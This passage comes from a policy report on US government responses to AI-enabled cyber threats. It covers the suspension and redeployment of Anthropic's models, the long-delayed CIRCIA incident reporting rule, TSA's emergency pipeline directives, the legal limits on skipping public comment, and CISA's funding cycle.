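Anthropic could apply for licences, ask officials to reconsider or go to court. Commerce's regulations also allow an appeal to the head of BIS, but the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. Court review is narrow because the 2018 Act excludes most claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or breached the Constitution.

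Anthropic chose to negotiate, but its customer Legion, which makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada, sued the US government. Legion called its loss "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as Reuters reported in NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, and argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case days after the controls ended, so the court did not rule on whether access is an export. An 18-day restriction can easily end before any court decides whether it was lawful, and the government could use the same legal theory in another letter.

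In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to create a "transparent, fair, clear" process based on technical facts, and said the letter did not meet that standard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for mandatory third-party testing two days before the letter, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in predictable decisions, but the House members asked for much the same things, including the criteria for lifting a restriction and the name of whoever decides. Kessler told the July hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

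Clearer standards need not slow an emergency decision. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could place models above a published technical threshold in a temporary category of the export list. Congress could also let Commerce suspend a model immediately, provided it gave written reasons within days, much as with an interim final rule.

### What the letter bought

Measured by the four steps, the letter was extremely fast. Legal authority already existed, the government needed no money or contract, and Anthropic carried out the order within hours on its own servers. The letter also gave Commerce leverage. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government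 earlier access to new models and their safeguards, computing power for testing, and prompt notice of significant ways round the safeguards. Some of those commitments continued earlier work, so they did not all result from the letter.

The suspension did not make any computer more secure. A hospital with an unpatched server on 12 June still had one on 30 June unless its technicians had fixed it. The letter could only delay attackers who needed these two models, and only for 18 days, which is between 5% and 20% of the 3 to 12 months by which open-weight models trail the leading ones. A longer suspension might have gained more by preventing distillation, but it could not have stopped other developers from reaching the same capability independently.

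A letter to one US company also does not restrict equivalent models from other developers. Anthropic reported that eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. If that is right, an attacker who wanted that particular ability could have used one of those models instead. Reddie noted that the government cannot practically contain a model's weights once a developer has published them. The export regulations also generally exempt software that is already widely available.

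Defenders also lost the tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it then fixed. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision, and Swire warned that weaker defences at European banks would also endanger American banks. Approved US organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for about two weeks. More than 100 institutions were on the approved list, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

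The episode may have had a longer-lasting effect on other developers. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objecting to the government "picking the customers". In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model if they did not follow the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409. Developers might cooperate for other reasons, but after June they had to consider that refusing could bring an export-control letter.

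### Other powers over developers

The Pentagon can refuse to buy from a company, which can hurt a developer but does not stop other customers from using its models. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A California judge ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

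The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. It fits remote access better than export law does in one respect, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But according to the Harvard essay, it was an even weaker basis for the June restriction. An amendment to the Act protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the existing emergency order on communications technology targets imports. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

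The Defense Production Act, better known for priority orders for goods, also lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order telling Commerce to collect reports from developers of the most powerful AI models. More than ten months later, in September 2024, BIS proposed a rule requiring those developers to report every quarter on their training plans, security measures and safety tests. A reporting duty cannot take a model off the market, but it could give officials a warning before release without the developer's consent. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

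## The US cyber incident reporting rule, 2022 to 2026

In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which ordered CISA to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks to the government. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review four and a half years later, in October 2026, and companies still did not have to report anything under it. Commerce could stop Anthropic's models in an evening because it already had the power to do so, but CISA had to write a rule before it could demand reports from private companies. It used the ordinary notice-and-comment process.

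| Date | Days since the law | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2022 | 0 | President Biden signs CIRCIA |
| 12 September 2022 | 181 | CISA asks the public for information before drafting |
| 15 March 2024 | 731 | Statutory deadline for a proposed rule |
| 4 April 2024 | 751 | CISA publishes the proposed rule |
| Early July 2024 | about 840 | The comment period closes |
| 4 October 2025 | 1,299 | CISA misses the statutory deadline for the final rule |
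| End of May 2026 | about 1,540 | CISA misses its own first target |
| 15–18 June 2026 | 1,553 | CISA holds town halls on the proposal |
| 30 September 2026 | 1,660 | CISA misses its second target |
| 1 October 2026 | 1,661 | CISA sends the final rule to OIRA |
| 11 November 2026 | 1,702 | OIRA is still reviewing the rule |

Congress was reacting to a run of attacks, most notably the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). That attack exposed the gap in May 2021, so counting from then adds ten months to every figure in the table.

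### What the reports would give defenders

Under CIRCIA, an organisation must report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress set both time limits in the Act but left CISA to define which organisations must report and which incidents count. Neither limit applies until CISA's rule takes effect.

CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would require an organisation in any of 16 sectors to report incidents if it were larger than a small business or met a criterion for its sector. The sector criteria cover hospitals and communications providers, among others, whatever their size. These organisations would have to report any incident that caused a substantial loss of data or service, a serious effect on safety, a significant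 disruption of operations or a significant compromise through a third party. CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations, produce 210,525 reports by 2033 and cost $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion.

Suppose a criminal group used a new AI tool to break into a hospital on a Monday, and the hospital noticed the same day. CISA would have the report by Thursday. CISA would then have to pass it to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours and immediately check it for technical traces that it could share without naming the hospital. The report would come too late to help a water utility that the group attacked on Wednesday, but a utility attacked the following week might recognise the intruders.

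Without the rule, the government has no complete picture of such attacks. Senate staff wrote in 2021 that no single agency could see all the cyberattacks on critical infrastructure from day to day. When the rule was proposed, more than three dozen federal reporting requirements were in force, but most covered one industry or one kind of organisation, and they differed on what to report, when and to whom. The hospital and the water utility might therefore report to different agencies, or not report at all.

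CISA already receives some incident reports. Civilian agencies must notify it within an hour of discovering an incident, and other organisations can report voluntarily. On 9 November 2026 CISA updated its voluntary form to make it easier for analysts to connect incidents that look unrelated, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). But a month with few voluntary reports may mean that there were few attacks or that few organisations chose to report them. This ambiguity matters after an evaluation warning, when officials need to know whether criminals have started to use the new capability.

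### What filled the time

Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule, and CISA took two years and 20 days. After six months, it asked the public for information and received about 130 comments. It then held listening sessions around the country and online, attended by about 730 people, and consulted every federal agency that already ran a reporting scheme. The Act had also created a council to reconcile those schemes. The Department of Homeland Security published the council's recommendations in September 2023, only six months before the proposal was due, and CISA used them in its draft.

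CISA extended the comment period from 60 days to 90 and received about 300 comments. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), the main objections were that the rule would cover too many companies, flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, do little to align with other rules and collect sensitive information from victims.

CISA had already addressed the objection about volume in its proposal. Some companies had raised it in 2022, and CISA replied that it was more worried about receiving too few reports than too many, because sparse reports hide patterns and technology can help manage a large volume. This is a good argument for spotting trends but a weaker one for helping victims, because that requires staff to contact them.

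The overlap with other reporting rules was harder to resolve. Under the Act, an organisation need not report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable, and that agency has signed an agreement to share it with CISA. But CISA's proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The rule would cover about 72,000 defence contractors that already report incidents to the Pentagon, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). By June 2026, two years after the proposal, officials had given few details of progress on the agreements.

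The public record shows the least activity in the 19 months after comments closed, part of which CISA presumably spent reviewing them. In 2025 the new Trump administration stalled the rule to get more feedback, according to Federal News Network. On 15 August 2025, seven weeks before the statutory deadline, the government published a new target of May 2026 for the final rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). CISA attributed the change to the number of comments and its wish to streamline the requirements, the law firm Hunton reports in *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

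CISA then announced town halls for March and April 2026 in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026). Almost two years after proposing to cover every larger company in 16 sectors, it was still asking basic questions, including whether to use size as a criterion at all. For chemical plants, the proposal had relied on a federal chemical-security programme whose legal authority expired in July 2023, assuming that Congress would renew it before the final rule. Congress had not renewed it, so CISA asked whether to use an environmental programme's criteria instead.

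CISA could not hold the town halls on schedule because funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed in the spring, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). It held them in June with more than 1,200 participants, and the last session came 77 days later than planned. Emil Sayegh, who runs the compliance company CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine that shutdowns had probably caused the repeated delays. The shutdowns explain some of the slippage in 2026, and may have reduced the time for drafting as well as delaying the meetings, but the government had already postponed the rule to May 2026 before the funding problems began. Federal rulemaking procedure also did not require CISA to hold town halls (Byte Back's *CISA announces rescheduled virtual town hall meetings for CIRCIA rulemaking* (2026)).

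At the June sessions, many companies asked CISA to drop the size criterion. Officials promised no changes but repeatedly asked speakers for exact wording, according to Fein and colleagues. In July the government set a new target of September for the final rule, while CISA was still "examining options", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. CISA sent the rule to OIRA on October 1.

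### Review at the White House

The public cannot see the draft final rule while OIRA reviews it, but companies and trade associations can ask to meet officials during the review. Lawyers at Wiley Rein urged them to do so in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. They suggested raising overlap, scope and deadlines, which companies had also raised in 2024 and again in June. Without seeing the draft, companies might object to provisions that CISA had already changed.

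The lawyers noted that the White House has cleared many final rules within a few weeks. Review can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until 30 December. On 11 November, when the rule had been with OIRA for 41 days, MeriTalk reported that it was still pending.

If OIRA takes the full 90 days and CISA publishes the rule immediately, the rule would probably take effect at the end of February 2027 at the earliest. CISA expects the rule to cost about $245 million a year, which should make it a "major" rule with a 60-day wait after publication. National Law Review (2026) also expected it to take effect in early 2027. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Infosecurity Magazine that CISA may then give companies several months to comply. On that timetable, the first compulsory reports would arrive about five years after Congress ordered them.

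It is not known how much the text has changed. In late September Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). If CISA has narrowed the rule sharply, defenders will receive fewer reports than the 2024 estimate implied.

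### Whether four and a half years is typical

Published figures on rulemaking time vary widely. The best-known come from GAO, which in 2009 followed 16 rules from start to finish. They took about four years on average, with a range of one year to nearly fourteen. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calculated in 2016 that rules with large economic effects took roughly two and a half years. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a median of 401 days.

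The Cato figure is so much lower partly because it covers only the time from the proposed rule to the final one. Counting this way would leave out the 751 days CISA spent on its rule before publishing a proposal.

| Figure | Where the count begins | Result | The CIRCIA rule on a similar count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 16 rules | Start of the agency's work | Average about 4 years | More than 4.5 years, unfinished |
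| Public Citizen | Before the proposal | Average roughly 2.5 years | More than 4.5 years, unfinished |
| Cato | Proposed rule | Median 401 days | 910 days to reach OIRA, unfinished |

One rule that takes fourteen years adds almost a year to the average of 16 rules but hardly changes the median. GAO's 16 rules were also case studies, so their average cannot be taken as typical of federal rules, most of which are routine. All three figures cover only rules that agencies finished, so they would leave out the Commerce Department's proposed reporting duty for AI developers, which never became final.

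The CIRCIA rule is slow by every count, though well within GAO's range. Two other recent cybersecurity rules, on the security of federal contractors, have been slow too. The government proposed them in 2023, and they were still unfinished in July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026). Three rules are a small sample, and the trade press writes more about late rules than punctual ones. GAO's count is more useful to an official planning a defence after a warning because it includes the months of drafting before a proposal, when systems are just as exposed as in the months after it.

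### Procedure, difficulty or choice

One explanation for slow rulemaking, long disputed among legal scholars, is the ossification thesis. Thomas McGarity argued in a 1992 article on "deossifying" rulemaking that courts, presidents and Congress had added so many analyses and reviews to notice and comment that agencies had become slow and reluctant to write rules. An agency that expects a lawsuit will answer every comment at length and collect evidence for every choice, so the procedure can take much longer than its formal waiting periods. For the CIRCIA proposal, CISA worked through 13 headings of regulatory analysis, including effects on small businesses, energy supply and children.

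Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the thesis in 2012 on several decades of Interior Department rules. They found that the department had kept issuing many rules, often fairly quickly, and concluded that the problem was less serious than critics supposed. Richard Pierce replied the same year that most of those rules were minor, while the thesis concerned the few large rules that industries fight over. His reply applies to the CIRCIA rule, which is large and contested. GAO's 2009 study attributed the differences among its 16 rules to the complexity of the issues, changes in managers' priorities and the amount of review.

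The formal waiting periods account for little of the delay in the CIRCIA rule. The comment period took 90 days and OIRA's review can take another 90, together about a tenth of the time since the Act passed. The indirect delay from procedure is harder to measure, because nobody outside CISA knows how many months its staff spent preparing for a possible lawsuit.

Technical difficulty explains part of the time CISA spent drafting the rule. CISA needed one definition of a serious incident that would work for a dam, a bank and a hospital, and it had to fit that definition to dozens of other agencies' existing rules. That was a reason to spend months on consultation in 2022 and 2023, but a weaker reason to reopen the size criterion in 2026, by which time CISA had had the written comments on it for more than 18 months.

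Political choices account for most of the time the rule took. Congress allowed 24 months for a proposal and 18 more for the final rule, so if CISA had met both deadlines, it would have finished in September 2025, three and a half years after the Act. That is 1,280 of the 1,661 days CISA took. The administration then added another year. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, welcomed the delay and called the draft "not good", because he wanted a single reporting rule to replace the many existing ones and thought CISA had just added another. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee instead urged CISA to finish promptly. Garbarino's complaint is reasonable, and a rule that spares companies from reporting twice would be worth some delay, but the government went without the reports in the meantime.

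The Act also orders CISA to publish a proposed rule before the final one, which leaves little room for the faster route of an interim final rule. Congress could instead have named a first group of organisations in the Act, such as large hospitals, and applied the 72-hour limit to them from a fixed date while CISA worked out the rest. Pipeline operators have had to report cyber incidents to CISA since 2021 because the Transportation Security Administration ordered them to, without first proposing a rule.

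## Emergency security orders after the Colonial Pipeline attack

On 8 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline announced that it had halted its pipelines because of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The shutdown of its 5,500 miles of pipe, which supply the East Coast with petrol and other fuels, lasted about a week. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security as well as airport checkpoints, issued a directive 19 days after the announcement, and critical pipeline operators had to comply from the next day.

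| Date | Days since the shutdown | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2021 | 0 | Colonial announces the shutdown |
| 28 May 2021 | 20 | TSA's first directive takes effect |
| 28 June 2021 | 51 | Operators' security assessments fall due |
| 26 July 2021 | 79 | TSA's second directive takes effect |
| 27 July 2022 | 445 | A rewritten second directive takes effect |
| 7 November 2024 | 1,279 | TSA proposes a permanent rule |
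| 5 February 2025 | 1,369 | The comment period closes |
| 26 June 2026 | 1,875 | The rule is still not final |

### The power TSA already had

A statute lets TSA issue an emergency directive without notice and comment if its administrator determines that the directive "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security". The directive lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it (Department of Homeland Security, *Ratification of Security Directive*, 2021). The board consists of four cabinet secretaries, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and a representative of the National Security Council, or their deputies. It ratified the first directive 36 days after it took effect and the second after 22 days. The board provides a limited check on a hasty administrator, because every member serves the same president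 and pipeline operators have no seat.

The statute does not require an attack to have happened, and Congress had authorised TSA to regulate pipeline security in 2007, so TSA could have issued the same directive years earlier. It relied on voluntary guidelines instead, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that TSA did not track which companies followed them. The 19 days measure how fast an agency can use an existing power once its leaders are willing to. TSA's leaders became willing only after the pipeline shutdown, fourteen years after Congress gave the agency its authority.

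The directive applied only to operators that TSA had already told they were critical, about 100 companies according to JD Supra. By keeping its list short, TSA avoided the argument over coverage that slowed CISA's reporting rule.

### What operators had to do, and how they changed it

Under the first directive, each operator had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a coordinator whom the government could reach at any hour, and assess its own defences. The assessment had to list any gaps and include a plan and timetable for closing them. An operator could comply fully by 28 June 2021 without changing any of its systems, so the directive gave the government information quickly but did not directly make pipelines harder to attack.

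The second directive went further by requiring specific protective measures, a plan for keeping fuel moving during an attack, and a yearly outside review of the network's design. CyberScoop reported that oil and gas trade associations disliked the directives, though later versions eased their concerns. Prescribing measures is difficult partly because office computers and pipeline controls need different treatment. A company can restart a laptop at lunchtime to install a patch, but restarting a pumping station's controller may require stopping the flow of fuel.

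In July 2022 TSA rewrote the second directive to set outcomes and let operators choose how to meet them. Each operator must now get TSA's approval for an implementation plan that describes its measures and schedule. It must also keep an incident response plan and assess its defences every year. According to the security company Dragos's summary of the 2025 version, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), the outcomes include separating networks so that an intruder in the office system cannot reach the pipeline controls, restricting who can log in, and monitoring continuously.

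Required outcomes suit a varied industry better than a fixed list of measures, but they slow installation because TSA has to read and approve each company's plan. The rewrite came a year after the original. TSA skipped public comment in 2021, then did much of the same work by consulting the industry while the first version was in force. Acting first and consulting later is probably right for an urgent threat, provided the first version does little harm while it lasts.

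The rail industry raised a similar complaint in November 2021, when Thomas Farmer of the Association of American Railroads told a House committee that planned rail directives were unnecessary and that TSA had not answered the industry's proposal from that summer (Progressive Railroading's *TSA’s new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR’s Farmer tells Congress*). TSA issued the directives the next month.

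### Renewing an emergency every year

Each directive expires after about a year, so TSA has to keep renewing it. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) lists ten pipeline directives, in two series, that TSA had issued by July 2024. Some renewals changed little, but the one in May 2022 doubled the time operators had to report an incident, from 12 hours to 24. Critical operators still had to submit plans under the second series in January 2026, according to a TSA notice summarised by PolicyRisk (2026).

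TSA justified the renewals by citing the continuing threat. The department's 2025 notice cited Chinese and Russian capabilities and an intelligence assessment that malicious actors had begun testing AI-developed malware against targets including pipelines. Officials have thus already used AI, alongside many conventional attacks, to help justify an emergency order. A company could still object that a directive in its fifth year is not one TSA must issue "immediately". The board has authorised TSA to extend directives without a fresh vote if only the expiry date changes, which makes renewal easier but weakens the claim that the directives respond to an emergency.

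TSA has been trying to replace the directives with a permanent rule. It asked for early comments in 2022 and published a proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, in November 2024. The rule would cover about 293 operators, 115 of them pipelines and the rest railways, transit agencies and bus companies. TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years. Pipeline and rail operators would have to evaluate their security every year against a federal framework, follow a TSA-approved plan, and report incidents within 24 hours. Bus companies would only have to meet the reporting requirement.

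The rule was still not final in June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service warned that President Trump's orders to cut regulation could delay it or narrow its scope. The Department of Homeland Security's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three actions that TSA planned for the fiscal year, and the pipeline rule is not one of them. The list covers only priorities, so the omission doesn't prove that TSA has dropped the rule. One of the three actions is a rule on vetting railway and bus workers, which had to go through the ordinary process and was nearly eighteen years past the August 2008 deadline set by Congress. TSA's emergency order had bound pipeline operators in 19 days.

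### The water memorandum

Water utilities face many of the same attackers, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, had no equivalent of TSA's power to issue directives to a whole industry. It relied instead on sanitary surveys, the inspections of public water systems that state officials already carried out every few years. In March 2023 EPA sent the states a memorandum interpreting the survey regulations as requiring inspectors to check the cybersecurity of the equipment that runs a water system. Rules that only interpret existing law are exempt from notice and comment, so EPA did not publish a proposal first.

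Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in court, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that EPA had written a new requirement and called it an interpretation. They also pointed to a 2018 law that requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including risks to their electronic systems. The states reasoned that because Congress had chosen that duty and exempted the smallest systems, EPA could not create a broader one by letter. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023, about four months after EPA sent it. EPA withdrew it in October, so no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

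EPA did have some emergency powers. The Safe Drinking Water Act lets it issue orders over a threatened attack on a water system, but only if the threat may present an imminent and substantial danger to health and state and local authorities have not acted. That power suits a known threat to a particular town but would be hard to use after a general warning that an AI model can break into pump controllers, because officials would have to show the danger and the lack of local action in each place. The United States has roughly 150,000 public water systems, compared with the 100 or so pipeline operators on TSA's list.

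### Good cause and interim final rules

An agency without a power like TSA's can still issue an interim final rule if it has ordinary rulemaking power and can establish good cause. It must briefly explain in the published rule why it could not take comments first. The same good-cause finding can also let it waive the usual wait before a rule takes effect.

Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 major interim final rules from 2013 to 2025 that GAO reviewed in its August 2026 study, or 71%. Of the 55 pandemic rules, 41 cited it, and the others relied on statutes. Agencies often gave more than one reason for the same rule:

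| Reason for skipping prior comment | Rules citing it, out of 82 | How agencies typically use it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary to the public interest | 75 | Emergencies and threats to public safety |
| Impracticable | 53 | Legal deadlines and shortage of time |
| Unnecessary | 13 | Technical corrections, or terms that a statute already fixes |

Interim rules often last. GAO found that agencies had not issued a later final rule for 64 of the 116 interim rules, though some of the newest may still get one. The public commented on 109 of the 116 after publication, and agencies that issued a later final rule almost always recorded how they had considered the comments.

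An agency can claim urgency even when the harm is months away. In one case from GAO's sample, four agencies issued an interim final rule in July 2021 to protect patients from surprise medical bills under a law that took effect the following January. They conceded that they might have finished the ordinary process by then, but said this would have left insurers and hospitals too little time to prepare. The same reasoning would apply to a cyber defence. If operators need six months to install it and an attack comes in month seven, a rule issued after six months of comments would be too late.

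### What courts have stopped

Good cause lets an agency skip a procedure but does not give it a power it lacks. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran into this limit during the pandemic. Its own emergency statute lets it issue a temporary standard at once if workers face a "grave danger" from a new hazard. On 5 November 2021 it used this power to require employers with at least 100 staff to make sure workers either were vaccinated or wore masks and took a weekly test. The standard covered about 84 million people.

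The Supreme Court halted OSHA's COVID-19 vaccine-or-test standard by six votes to three on 13 January 2022, 69 days after it was published. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* the majority held that Congress had empowered the agency to set workplace safety standards, not broad public-health measures. It reasoned that the danger was not specific enough to work because people could also catch COVID-19 at home, at school or at a sports match. The dissenters replied that the virus spreads readily in shared workplaces and that the statute covers new hazards even if they also exist elsewhere. OSHA withdrew the standard later that month.

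On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court voted five to four to let a narrower rule proceed. The rule required vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that receive money from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programmes for older and poorer people. The Department of Health and Human Services had issued it as an interim final rule and claimed good cause. The majority accepted that putting the rule into force before the winter flu season would prevent infections and deaths, and did not treat the two months officials spent writing it as a sign that the matter wasn't urgent.

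| Emergency measure | Basis for acting without prior comment | Reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA pipeline directives, 2021 | Statute on emergency directives | About 100 operators | Still in force in January 2026 |
| EPA water memorandum, 2023 | New reading of an inspection rule | Public water systems nationwide | Court suspended it; EPA withdrew it |
| OSHA vaccination-or-testing standard, 2021 | Statute on emergency workplace standards | About 84 million workers | Supreme Court halted it |
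| Health-worker vaccination rule, 2021 | Good cause exception | Staff of federally funded facilities | Supreme Court let it proceed |

The size of a measure doesn't decide whether courts uphold it. The health-worker rule covered millions of people, and the Court upheld it because it saw vaccinating hospital staff as close to what the department had always done when setting health and safety conditions for federal money. An agency planning a cyber rule should therefore ask first whether Congress has given it authority over the system at risk, and then whether it has time for public comment.

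### Whether a test result would be enough

No court has decided whether an evaluation warning alone amounts to good cause. The closest decisions concern other predicted harms, and they reach different conclusions.

In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the government had good cause to skip public comment on rules that let it revoke pilots' licences on security grounds. Officials had issued the rules sixteen months after the September 2001 attacks, and relied on the risk of further attacks, not on a specific plot. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014) the same court accepted that a financial emergency might in principle justify skipping comment, but found too little evidence that a fund for telephone captioning services was about to run out of money. A prediction can thus be enough if the agency supports it with evidence.

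A government lawyer could reasonably defend issuing a rule based on an AI test before taking comments. Testers have demonstrated the capability, and open-weight models may well match it before an agency could finish an ordinary rule. If the agency took comments first, the defence would arrive after the threat. Publishing a proposal might even reveal to attackers which systems were unprotected.

The company challenging the rule would answer that a test result does not predict an attack, and that if every improvement in AI counted as an emergency, agencies could skip public comment on almost any rule about computers. It would also point to any delay, since an agency that was warned in April and acted in December would struggle to explain why it could not have taken comments for 60 of those days.

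Secrecy could also weaken the government's case. The agency must give its reasons in the published rule, but the framework in Executive Order 14409 relies on classified tests. An agency that can publish only "officials have seen evidence" would look more like the agency that lost in *Sorenson* than the one that won in *Jifry*. Courts can sometimes examine classified evidence in private, but that does not help companies that want to respond to it.

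A narrow rule would have the best chance in court. For example, if tests showed that a model could take over a certain type of hospital device, the health department could require hospitals that take federal money to disconnect those devices from the internet within 30 days. The Supreme Court accepted that kind of power in 2022, and the rule would address a harm to patients and be based on evidence about the same equipment. A rule that ordered every company in 16 sectors to improve its cybersecurity because of the same tests would probably fail. A TSA order would face less doubt than either rule, because TSA's statute lets it act when the administrator judges that immediate action is necessary and does not mention good cause.

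Evidence of real attacks would strengthen any of these rules, but it takes time to appear. On 13 November 2026, 220 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the FBI issued an advisory on ARTEX, the AI tool that investigators suspected in the CIA breach. Attackers had used it to automate several stages of intrusions against targets including energy companies, according to The Post Newspaper's *RRC Commissioner Christian Sounds Alarm on AI-Fueled Cyber Threats* (2026). On 24 November, amid widespread outages that he did not blame on AI alone, the Texas oil and gas regulator Wayne Christian urged energy companies to close their vulnerabilities. TSA's directives already applied to critical pipeline operators, but not to oil and gas producers.

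## Paying for defence: the US budget cycle and CISA

TSA could order pipeline companies to improve their security at their own expense. But a rural hospital or a small town's water utility often needs public money or free help from CISA, and CISA can spend only what Congress has appropriated. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, CISA's annual funding had lapsed, and its parent department, Homeland Security, was in the 53rd day of a shutdown.

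| Date | Days since 7 April 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2026 | −4 | The White House publishes its 2027 budget request |
| 30 April 2026 | 23 | The department's 2026 funding becomes law and the shutdown ends |
| 2 June 2026 | 56 | Executive Order 14409 gives agencies new tasks |
| 12 June 2026 | 66 | A House committee completes its 2027 Homeland Security bill |
| 2 September 2026 | 148 | President Trump signs a stopgap that lasts until 11 December |
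| 1 October 2026 | 177 | Fiscal year 2027 begins |
| 12 November 2026 | 219 | Senate appropriators release their Homeland Security bill |
| 11 December 2026 | 248 | The stopgap expires |
| 1 October 2027 | 542 | Fiscal year 2028 begins |

### Why the warning missed the 2027 budget

A US fiscal year is named after the year in which it ends. Agencies begin their budget requests about 18 months before the year starts, so CISA began planning for fiscal 2027 around spring 2025. Agencies send their requests to the White House budget office in the autumn, and the president is supposed to publish the full budget in early February. The White House published the 2027 request on 3 April 2026, about two months late and four days before Anthropic's announcement.

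The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 money for the clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury had little chance to do so, because the order that created the clearinghouse came two months after the request. The order relies on existing appropriations and makes all the work "subject to the availability of appropriations" (Federal Register). The Treasury therefore had to build the clearinghouse with money that Congress had appropriated for other work.

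The administration could have amended its request after the order, and Congress could have added money without being asked. The House committee finished its Homeland Security bill ten days after the order, but Senate appropriators had until November. Their Treasury bill keeps the department's cybersecurity account at its 2026 level of $59 million, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). The appropriators were worried that AI models could exploit unknown flaws at banks and directed the Treasury to brief them on the risk within 180 days of the bill becoming law. If the bill became law on 31 March 2027, the briefing would be due in late September, almost 18 months after the warning.

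Fiscal 2028, which begins on day 542, is the first year whose regular budget request could take full account of the warning. If Congress is as late with that budget as it was with the department's 2026 budget, the money will arrive on day 754, more than two years after the warning. By then open-weight models will probably have had the same capability for at least a year.

### CISA before and after the cuts

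CISA's budget was already shrinking. Its budget was $2.873 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). For 2026 the administration requested $2.378 billion, and Congress provided $2.605 billion. That was $268 million less than the year before, though the bill set aside $20 million for hiring, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. For 2027 the administration requested $2.487 billion.

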